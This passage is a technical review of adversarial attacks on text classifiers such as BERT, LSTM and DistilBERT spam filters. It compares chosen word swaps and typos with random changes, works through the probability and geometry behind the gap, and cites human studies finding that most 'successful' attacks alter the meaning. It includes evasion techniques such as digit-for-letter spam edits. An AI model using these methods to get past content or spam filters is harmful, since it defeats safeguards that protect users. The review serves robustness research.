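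That is a much smaller multiple than TextBugger's, mainly because the random changes did more damage. They made the LSTM misclassify about 22% of IMDB reviews, compared with 0.8% in the TextBugger test. This test allowed changes to up to 20% of the words instead of 10%, and WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a randomly chosen synonym often doesn't fit the context. Some of the misclassified reviews may have changed in meaning. The ratio between the success rates of chosen and random changes therefore depends on how much the random changes disrupt the text as well as on how good the attack is.

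Chosen changes had a smaller advantage over random ones on SST-2, whose short sentences leave few words to change. The genetic attack did better there, but it took its candidate replacements from word vectors, and Mozes and colleagues had doubled its distance limit for SST-2 after the original limit gave poor results. Against RoBERTa on IMDB, the genetic attack did slightly worse than the procedure that picks words at random and then takes the most damaging synonym.

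### What share of the versions fail?

Yang and colleagues (2022) drew 5,000 random versions of each text and estimated the text's robust fraction as the share that the classifier labeled correctly. Testing only one random version of each text gives an average over the whole collection, but it can't show whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few fragile texts.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the probability that this estimate is wrong by ε or more:

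Pr(|estimate − PR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep that probability below δ, the sample must satisfy

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Yang and colleagues' figure of 5,000 versions comes from setting ε to 0.025 and δ to 0.005. Dividing ln(400), about 5.99, by 2ε², which is 0.00125, gives about 4,800 samples, which they rounded up. The formula doesn't include the size of the perturbation set, so a long review needs no more samples than a short one. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The guarantee applies to each text separately, so among 1,000 texts, up to five estimates could be expected to miss by more than 2.5 percentage points.

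They also attacked the classifiers with their own search method, which extends the most promising versions one word at a time. The comparison is fairer than most because the attack and the random samples used the same candidate lists, with up to five synonyms per word, and the same limit of 25% changed words.

Against BERT on IMDB, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of reviews and replaced about 4.5 words on average. Yet for 90.66% of reviews, more than nine in ten randomly changed versions kept the right label. Results were similar on the shorter MR texts, where the attack succeeded on 65.0% of texts against BERT and 74.4% against an LSTM. More than nine in ten randomly changed versions kept the right label for 90.97% of MR texts with BERT and 79.22% with the LSTM.

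The random versions could change far more words than the attack needed to. A quarter of an average IMDB review is about 54 words, and a uniform draw will usually change close to that many if the review has enough replaceable words, because there are far more ways to change 50 words than five. BERT therefore usually gave the same answer after roughly ten times as many changes as the attack made. A random test limited to four or five changes would probably have shown even fewer failures.

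The attack's 89.9% success rate is best compared with the chance that a single random version of a review fails, averaged over all reviews. The published shares only place that chance between about 1% and 18%, so the attack could be anywhere from five to nearly a hundred times as likely to succeed as one random draw. The 9.34% of reviews that fell short of the 0.9 mark is not a comparable figure, because it counts reviews where at least a tenth of the random versions fail, while the attack's rate counts reviews with at least one failure that the attack could find.

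On a smaller sample of reviews, Yang and colleagues also tested every version with up to three words replaced. Replacing one word was enough to change BERT's answer on 12.66% of IMDB reviews. The figure rose to 25.91% with up to two replacements and 38.48% with up to three. Because the test was exhaustive, these are exact worst-case error rates for their word lists. Even a perfect attacker would therefore need more than three replacements to succeed on most reviews.

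### One try or many

A robust fraction of 0.9 is mostly reassuring for a user who writes one version of a review, but less so when someone can keep trying. If one in ten versions fails, ten random tries have a 65% chance of finding a failure, and 44 tries have a 99% chance. Random trying requires only hard-label access and no search method.

TextBugger's 0.8% success rate for random changes to IMDB reviews therefore doesn't establish how much repeated draws would help. If every review had the same 0.8% chance of fooling the LSTM on each draw, 250 draws per review would fool it on about 87% of them, which matches the attack's success rate. But if the same 0.8% of reviews fooled it on every draw and the rest never did, more draws would make no difference. The truth is somewhere between these extremes, and one draw per review isn't enough to determine where.

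If a classifier correctly labels all 5,000 randomly sampled versions of a text, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of all versions fail. In a set of 10³¹ versions, that limit still allows for up to about 6 × 10²⁷ adversarial examples.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tested repeated random choices against BERT on MR. Their basic version goes through the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each and keeps it if the score moves in the right direction. It differs from random noise because it uses the scores, but it never compares two replacements. Under strict similarity rules, it succeeded on 11.5% of texts. A version that could go back over the text and keep sampling succeeded on 17.3%. The best search method, particle swarm optimisation, reached 22.0% but used about 2,456 queries per text, compared with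 15 for repeated sampling.

Random choice came so close because the rules permitted few substitutions. The average word in the vocabulary had 0.72 permitted neighbours, and words with at least one averaged only 2.63. With the rules removed, the basic version succeeded on 68.3% of texts but changed half of their words, while the greedy search succeeded on all of them and changed 9.2% of the words. Berger and colleagues concluded that under the strict rules the options were too easy to exhaust for the benchmark to compare search methods meaningfully. Comparisons between attacks and noise have the same problem when the set of possible perturbations is very small, because a few random tries cover most of it and hide the value of choosing.

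The comparison also depends on how many queries an attack is allowed. Yoo and colleagues (2020) found that the ranking of the attacks changed as they raised the query limit, which went as high as 20,000 per text on Yelp. A study that compares random changes with an attack at only one query limit therefore measures the difference only at that limit.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, compared random and guided search on sentiment classifiers trained to resist synonym swaps. They were looking for new sentences whose predicted label flips when one word is replaced with a synonym, rather than adversarial examples of the original text. To reach these sentences, they changed up to six words of the original, with no need to preserve its meaning. In one example, an ordinary LSTM without training against synonym swaps labelled "a sometimes tedious film" negative both before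 and after "occasionally" replaced "sometimes". In "a sometimes disturbing film", the same swap changed the label from negative to positive.

| Classifier, trained to resist synonym swaps | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 18.8% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| LSTM | 15.2% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 25.1% | 96.2% |

Both searches took new words from the same language model and could make at most six changes, so a looser word list doesn't explain the guided search's roughly four- to fivefold advantage. But the guided search examined many sentences and kept the best 20 at each step, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many random sentences they tried. Even on classifiers built to withstand synonym swaps, random rewording led to a vulnerable sentence for between a seventh and a quarter of the test sentences.

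### Typing errors

Random synonyms poorly imitate users' accidental changes. Typing errors are closer and tend to do more damage. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) added keyboard errors to film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on the clean sentences. One typo in a random word reduced it to 86.1%, and one in the word with the largest gradient reduced it to 69.0%.

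With more typos, random placement became more damaging than the gradient method. Seven typos in random words lowered accuracy to 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for the gradient method. Ten random typos lowered it to 39.3%, while the gradient method remained at 53.0% because it kept choosing words that already contained typos. A badly designed attack can therefore do less harm than random placement, and a comparison at only one number of typos could favor either method.

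Even for randomly chosen words, the procedure Sun and colleagues describe generates several typos and keeps the one that harms the classifier most. The accuracy of 39.3% also suggests that the typos were selected, since the task has two equally common answers and fully random typos would normally leave a classifier guessing at around 50%. The figures for random words therefore overstate the effect of accidental typos.

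Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. People noticed something wrong in about 46 of 100 sentences when five typos were placed in random words, compared with about 19 when the typos were placed by gradient. The difference may partly arise because the gradient method tends to put several typos in the same words.

*Noisy Text Data* (2020) disputes the emphasis on important words. In its experiments on IMDB and SST-2, typos in randomly chosen words were enough to substantially reduce BERT's performance. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes similar results. In a 2021 evaluation by Moradi and Samwald, artificial misspellings reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 33% in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis. In a 2019 study by Yang and Gao, misspellings hurt BERT's performance much more than adding or removing whole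 words did.

So the small losses in TextBugger's control don't carry over to every kind of noise. A classifier that handles synonyms well can still do badly on misspelled text, even when nobody chose the misspellings to fool it. But these typos all came from programs. Sun and colleagues took some of theirs from Wikipedia's lists of common misspellings, which makes the individual errors realistic but not their number or position. None of the studies compared here measured how much accuracy a sentiment or topic classifier loses on its own users' errors. That loss could be well below their figures for heavy artificial noise and well above those for gentle synonym swaps.

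### Two tests from 2026

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam text messages. It classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a small set of spam messages, replacing letters with digits (as in "netw0rk cust0mer"), inserting spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. No message went from "spam" to "legitimate". The classifier had originally missed one of the messages, and the letter changes raised its spam probability from near 0 to near 1.

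Nobody looked at the classifier's answer and then tried a different edit, so this test doesn't show that a modern classifier resists evasion. The edits weren't random either, so the result doesn't estimate an average error. The sample was also too small to rule out frequent failures. Even if ten messages had all stayed on the spam side, the true rate of successful evasion by these edits could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Hummel and colleagues describe the experiment as a limited robustness check and do not claim that such classifiers are safe from attack.

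*DecisionRobust* (2026) comes closer to a fair design. It tests Jev, the commercial model from the first section, on inputs that Jev had originally handled correctly, and it runs two baselines on the same inputs as the attacks. The first baseline submitted each request eight times unchanged. In the second, another language model wrote four paraphrases without access to the right answer or Jev's responses. The paraphrases had to pass the same checks as the attacks, and a rejected paraphrase still counted as one of the four tries.

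Older studies could do without repeated requests because an LSTM or a BERT classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text. Jev sometimes changed its decision on an identical request, so without the repeats a tester could mistake that variation for the effect of an attack. In all 16 groups of text data, the repeats failed less often than the combined attacks succeeded, so ordinary variation doesn't account for the attacks' results. However, combining several attacks gives them more chances to succeed than any single method would have. The tasks also extend beyond sentiment and topics, so the result supports a gap between chosen and unchosen inputs on a current model but doesn't measure its size for the classifiers discussed here.

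## Why can a classifier withstand random changes and fail on chosen ones?

Random changes to a text push a classifier's score in both directions and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker picks changes that all push it the same way.

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive with a log-odds score of 2.0. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "positive" and the probability of "negative". A score of 2.0 corresponds to 88% confidence, and the label flips when the score drops below zero. The review has 20 replaceable words with four alternatives each, which makes 80 possible single-word swaps. Each swap shifts the score by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and shifts from different words add up.

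An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can submit each swap separately and learn all 80 shifts. On average, the four most damaging swaps in different words lower the score by 0.73, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.50. Together they lower it by 2.4, to −0.4, and confidence in "positive" falls to 40%. The attacker needs 81 queries to find these swaps, including one for the original, although the review has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

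Random shifts grow much more slowly, because their variances add up rather than the shifts themselves:

standard deviation of the total shift from k random swaps = 0.3 × √k

For four swaps, the standard deviation of the total is 0.6. To flip the label, the total would have to fall 2.0 / 0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 2,300 tries. For 20 swaps, the standard deviation is 1.34, so the total has to fall only 1.49 standard deviations below its average, and the label flips about 7% of the time.

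| Words changed | Standard deviation of random shift | Random swaps flip the label | Average fall from the best swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | almost never | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1 in 2,300 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 in 57 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 1 in 15 | 6.2 |

When all 20 words change, the shift from chosen replacements is about 4.6 times the standard deviation of the shift from random ones, close to √20. With 200 replaceable words, the ratio would be about 14.6.

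The example assumes that random swaps don't raise or lower the score on average. If each one lowered it by an average of 0.05, 20 of them would lower it by an average of 1.0 and flip the label about 23% of the time. A drift like this is likely when changes destroy evidence, as a typo does when it turns "terrible" into a word the classifier doesn't know. This may be why typing errors did much more damage than synonyms in some of the tests above.

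The gap between random and chosen changes also depends on the classifier starting with a large margin. At a score of 0.3, four random swaps would flip the label 31% of the time. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that when typical inputs lie almost on the boundary between two classes, random changes expose the weakness too.

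### Where the small shifts come from

Some real classifiers are exactly additive. Naive Bayes, for example, gives each word a weight based on how often it occurs in each class, then adds the weights. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) tested naive Bayes and an LSTM on spam, sentiment and fake news classification, using an attack that replaced about 10% of the words on average.

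| Task | Classifier | Unchanged texts | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Naive Bayes | 97.1% | 97.7% | 15.1% |
| Spam emails | LSTM | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Yelp reviews | Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Fake news | Naive Bayes | 90.7% | 84.0% | 51.0% |
| Fake news | LSTM | 93.1% | 94.6% | 30.0% |

A shallow, simple classifier can therefore withstand random changes and still fail on chosen ones. On the spam task, the additive model was even easier to fool than the neural network.

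Kuleshov and colleagues trace much of the problem to chance. "Definitely" and "certainly" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews overall, but in a finite training set one of the two words will appear slightly more often in positive reviews. The classifier then treats that word as weak evidence of a positive review, and an attacker can swap one word for the other.

Their variance formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. If a neutral word should occur n times in each class, its Naive Bayes weight has a variance of about 2/n, and a swap between two such words has a variance of about 4/n. A standard deviation of 0.3, as in the example, then corresponds to n ≈ 44. Words that occur a few dozen times in each class can therefore produce shifts of this size by luck alone. The expected number of neutral words whose weight exceeds a threshold γ is

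V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where V is the number of neutral words, σ is the standard deviation of their weights, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With 10,000 neutral words and n = 44, about 230 would have weights above 0.43 in favour of "positive". Four times as much training data would halve σ, but larger collections also bring in new rare words.

If chance correlations cause these failures, attacks should favour rare words, whose weights are the least reliable. Mozes and colleagues found that replacement words were consistently less frequent in the training data than the words they replaced. *Less is More* (2023) reports that attacks also tend to produce sequences of words that occur less often in the training set. Neither result proves that chance correlations are the cause, since a classifier could handle rare words badly for other reasons.

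Classifiers trained on the same data should also share some of these accidents. Kuleshov and colleagues' attacks on Naive Bayes reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp from 94.7% to 80.8%, although random changes barely affected the LSTM. But the same texts reduced the accuracy of Naive Bayes to 44.5%, so most of the weakness was specific to the classifier under attack.

### The square root of the number of dimensions

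The √20 in the example has a counterpart in a theorem about images. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, which a classifier divides into a region for each label. The smallest adversarial change takes the shortest route to the boundary of the image's region. A random change spreads its length over all d dimensions, so typically only about 1/√d of that length points towards the boundary.

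Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived the resulting factor of √d for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly:

size of random noise needed ≈ √d × size of the smallest adversarial change

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so √d is about 388. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise even on a photograph very close to the boundary.

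The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who can combine only m randomly drawn directions but finds the best change within them. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the factor is √100 = 10, so the necessary change for the photograph is 10 times the minimum, down from about 388 times. Tests on four image networks agreed closely with the formula, with average factors between 10.4 and 11.0.

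In the review example, suppose the attacker knows the shifts for only five of the 20 words. Choosing the best alternative for those five and changing the other 15 at random flips the label about 36% of the time, compared with 7% when all 20 changes are random. The attacker in the theorem knows more, including exactly which change to make within the m available directions. For a linear score, learning this takes roughly one query per direction.

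### Why the theorem is only an analogy for words

The theorem assumes that an attacker can move any distance in any direction. A writer can replace "film" with "movie" but cannot move 3% of the way from one to the other. Classifiers turn words into vectors, so a review is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but almost none of the points near it correspond to actual words. Swapping one word for another also moves the review a fixed distance, which may take it well beyond the area where the boundary is nearly flat.

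It isn't clear what d should be, either. The review example behaves as if d were the number of replaceable words, but only because every word has shifts of similar size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show how much this matters for sparse noise, which concentrates on a few of an input's numbers and is the closest of their cases to swapping a few words. For a linear classifier, the factor is then of the order of

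d × (largest weight) / (length of the weight vector).

This factor is √d if all weights are equal in size. It rises to d if all the weight is on one number, because an attacker changes that number while random noise usually changes others. By analogy, the gap should be widest for a text classifier that relies on a few words, though the formula doesn't give an exact factor for text.

The role of dimension is unsettled even for images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced photographs to several sizes and found that attacks became easier as the number of dimensions increased. But real photographs violated the assumptions behind most geometric explanations, and the study did not establish whether the cause is geometry or how neural networks work. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)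 concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### Misleading versions can be rare and still be everywhere

Counting versions avoids the problem of directions and distances. The example review has 95 trillion versions, with each word kept or replaced by one of its four alternatives. A version drawn uniformly at random flips the label about 5% of the time, so the robust fraction, the share of versions that keep the label, is about 95%. Yet more than four trillion versions mislead the classifier. Among the 1.24 million versions with exactly four changed words, about 530 do so on average. Yang and colleagues observed this pattern in BERT, whose robust fraction was above 0.9 for most IMDB reviews even though their attack nearly always succeeded.

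A theorem in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) makes the idea precise for strings of n yes-or-no choices. It fits a perturbation set in which each of n words has exactly one alternative. If a share μ of the versions fails, then at least half of all versions lie within

√(−n × ln μ / 2)

swaps of a failing one, whatever the classifier. With 200 replaceable words and a failure share of 1%, the formula gives 21.5, so about 22 swaps are enough. A random test would report 99% success on this text, while half of its versions would be about a tenth of their words away from a mistake. The guarantee concerns a typical random version, though. The original text is only one member of the set and may lie farther from the nearest failure.

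Random changes can also undo an attack. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021), masking 40% of the words in adversarial texts restored the correct label for about half of them. Replacing words with random synonyms also restored many labels, and did less harm to ordinary texts than masking did. The additive example suggests that this happens because the attack depends on a few swaps that all push the score in the same direction. Redrawing those words at random brings the score back to around 2.0.

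### What happens when someone keeps trying

Someone who submits random versions of a text until the classifier gets one wrong can find even rare failures. If the classifier misclassifies a share q of the versions, this takes 1/q tries on average. At q = 1%, the average is 100 tries, and the chance of success is 50% within 69 tries and 95% within 299.

An attacker who finds a version that fools the classifier can reuse or share it without repeating the search. The number of versions an attacker can try depends on the service's query limits.

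The average of 100 tries applies only if every text has the same failure rate. Suppose half of the texts fail in 1.9% of their versions and the other half in 0.1%. The overall rate is still 1%, but the average number of tries rises to about 526, because texts in the second half take 1,000 on average.

Higher confidence protects a classifier much better against repeated random changes than against chosen ones. If the example review started at a score of 4.0, or 98% confidence, changing all 20 words at random would flip the label only about once in 700 tries. An attacker who knew how much each swap shifts the score would need about eight swaps instead of four.

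In the original example, a person who can see the classifier's scores could try one random word swap at a time and keep each one that lowers the score, instead of retrying blindly. This would take about 17 attempted swaps and change about eight words.

For images, retrying seems much less effective. Sutton and colleagues consider a flat boundary at distance ε in n dimensions and random noise drawn from a ball of radius δ. The chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

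½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a small image with 3,072 numbers and noise ten times the size of the smallest adversarial change, that is about one in ten million. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each image that an attack had fooled. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changes up to twice the attack's size succeeded at least once on 0.17% of test images. At up to ten times the size, the figure was about 41%. (Both are medians over several two-class tasks.)

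The 41% is far more than the formula allows, so either the attack missed smaller changes or the boundaries were not flat at that scale. On larger photographs from ImageNet, noise up to ten times the attack's size fooled the network ResNet50 on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. There are fewer ways to change a text, and each change is a bigger step, so random changes are more likely to fool a text classifier than these image results suggest.

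### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Yang and colleagues interpret adversarial word swaps as generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new inputs that resemble its training data. They suppose that a user chooses between synonyms roughly at random. Every version in the perturbation set is then a text that somebody might write, and an attack finds the ones that the classifier would misclassify anyway.

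Research on images gives this view some support. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a formula for linear classifiers:

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate under random noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If 1% of noisy images fail when σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy images are typically 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The formula also works for the review example, where a 7% failure rate and a standard deviation of 1.34 give the margin of 2.0.

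Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of several neural networks were roughly where this formula predicted. They conclude that adversarial examples are unsurprising in a classifier that makes mistakes under noise. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) goes further, showing that reducing generalisation error is the only way to make adversarial examples less frequent in an artificial task with points on two spheres. The paper warns that the relationship may be more complicated for real data, and Ford and colleagues found an exception in a classifier of handwritten digits, which had learned to resist small adversarial changes but did no better under random noise.

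A classifier can also be fragile even if it makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues describe images of either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the background very slightly brighter in the vertical ones. A linear classifier can label every image correctly from overall brightness alone, but a barely visible change in brightness then flips its answer. A classifier that recognised the direction of the line would be just as accurate and much harder to fool.

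Similarly, Kuleshov and colleagues note that one harmless word may really be more common in spam than another, and give dogs and cats as an example. A filter that uses this pattern makes fewer mistakes on new emails, so improving generalisation need not remove it, but an attacker can still exploit it. More data would remove the accidental difference between "definitely" and "certainly" but would confirm a real one between "dogs" and "cats".

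The comparison with rolling a die is also doubtful, because people don't choose synonyms with equal probability. Attacks tend to use words and combinations that are rare in the training data, so many failures may be mistakes on unusual text, which even a classifier that handles ordinary text well could make.

Other explanations place the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. This interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be large in the worst case, like the shifts in the review example. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops the same idea. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest instead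 that networks' categories are far too broad. The images that one network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of that class. These explanations may well be compatible, but the evidence comes mainly from images.

Yang and colleagues' results on SNLI suggest that a text classifier that generalises better is not necessarily harder to attack. BERT was more accurate than an LSTM, by 90.5% to 84.4%, and also had better robust fractions. But when they tried every permitted single-word replacement, at least one changed BERT's answer for 71.4% of the sentence pairs, compared with 56.9% for the LSTM.

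## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

If an attack changes "a riveting film" to "a baffling film" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the new label is probably correct. Most of the success rates above count every altered text that passed the attack's automatic checks, whether or not a reader would still give it the original label.

### What label do readers give?

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. They report no results for unaltered reviews, so some of the 7.7% of responses that disagreed may reflect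 reviews that were already ambiguous.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey that included unaltered texts. The 378 participants read texts of up to 50 words from three sentiment datasets. Nine word-swapping attacks had altered some of the texts to fool DistilBERT. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The table shows six of the attacks.

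| Attack | Original label | Suspected as computer-altered | Meaning preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

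With only two labels, a reader who can make nothing of a text will still guess right half the time, so 71.9% agreement doesn't mean that 71.9% of the texts kept their label. Suppose readers agree with the label of an intact text 88.8% of the time, and all the other texts have lost any clear sentiment. The share v of intact texts then satisfies

0.888v + 0.5(1 − v) = 0.719,

which gives v = 56%. If the other texts have instead taken on the opposite sentiment, readers would give them the original label only 11.2% of the time, and v would be 78%. The same calculation gives 88% to 94% for the genetic attack and 14% to 57% for BAE. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity rule of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues compared, and that rule evidently did little to protect the label.

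Newer attacks have not solved the problem. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label reviews altered by five attacks that need only hard-label access. Depending on the attack, the volunteers gave the original sentiment to between 63% and 70% of the short MR reviews and between 64% and 91% of the longer IMDB reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that LBA, their own attack, preserves the original meaning. LBA scored highest on both datasets, but its 70% on MR is poor given that guessing would give 50%.

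### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge individual word swaps instead of whole texts. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed the workers each changed word in a window of eleven words. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

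An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and v is the share of valid swaps. For TextFooler, v is 0.24. The next table applies the formula to an invented mix of attacks. In the real data, 26% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on Yelp and 11% on AG News changed only one or two words.

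| Words changed | Share of attacks | Chance that all swaps are valid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 16% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 24% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The contributions add up to 3.8%. Using the real numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues calculated that the share of successful attacks that were valid was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid.

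Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each swap's validity is independent of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues accept that this is false but argue that it makes their estimate of the attacks' validity too high. Readers probably judge swaps more strictly when several words have changed. Also, every attack except PWWS chooses its final swap partly for similarity to the original, so the earlier swaps should be worse than average.

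That second argument weakens their conclusion for texts with a single swap, which make up almost two-thirds of the texts in the example. The only swap is also the final one, so it should be valid more than 24% of the time. Texts also differ in how easily their words can be replaced. Suppose 44% of swaps are valid in half of the texts and 4% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three swaps in one text are all valid rises from 1.4% to 4.3%. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

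The samples were also small. Three of the 100 BAE swaps were valid, which is consistent with a true valid share of about 1% to 9%. The finding that most of these attacks damage the meaning is therefore much more reliable than the exact range of 96% to 99%.

### Synonyms for the wrong sense

Many bad swaps come from words with more than one sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

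Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as the text used it. 75.4% matched a different sense of the word, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. One text reported that a scientist had analysed a poisoned politician's blood, and PWWS changed this to "analyzed his lineage".

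A program assigned a sense to each original word, and it will have made some mistakes. WordNet also separates senses so finely that a synonym for a closely related sense can still be acceptable, while a synonym for the right sense can sound wrong in context. The 20.2% is therefore only a rough guide to how many swaps a reader would accept.

Attacks that take replacement words from word vectors or from BERT start with even fewer true synonyms. Among 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the original word and 1.01 for a wrong one. BERT's suggestions for a hidden word included an average of 0.08 synonyms for the right sense and 0.36 for a wrong one. WordNet doesn't connect most of the other candidates with the original word.

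The automatic checks that should reject bad candidates miss many of them:

- **Word similarity** separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly in counter-fitted vectors. It is poor at separating the right sense from the wrong one, with a score of 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
- **Sentence similarity** hardly reacts to a few changed words. Texts with antonyms put in scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even after up to ten swaps for random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or more, close to the minimum that many attacks require.
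- **Grammar checking** overlooks wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

### What stricter rules leave

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested how an attack's success rate changes when the altered texts have to satisfy readers. They separated four requirements that earlier papers had often treated as one: an altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap closely with the original, and avoid looking tampered with. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet breaks the first requirement. Opening the line with "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious.

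In "Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language", readers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper required an average of at least 4 to count the meaning as preserved. The genetic attack scored 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. The paper then used readers' judgements to set new limits for TextFooler. It raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and allowed no changes that introduced new errors detected by LanguageTool. The table shows the results against BERT.

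| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On SNLI, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. On IMDB, the limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Removing it brought the success rate back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the limit on sentence similarity and 15.0% without the grammar check. A better search method barely helped. Under the strict rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR texts, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, and used more than 160 times as many queries.

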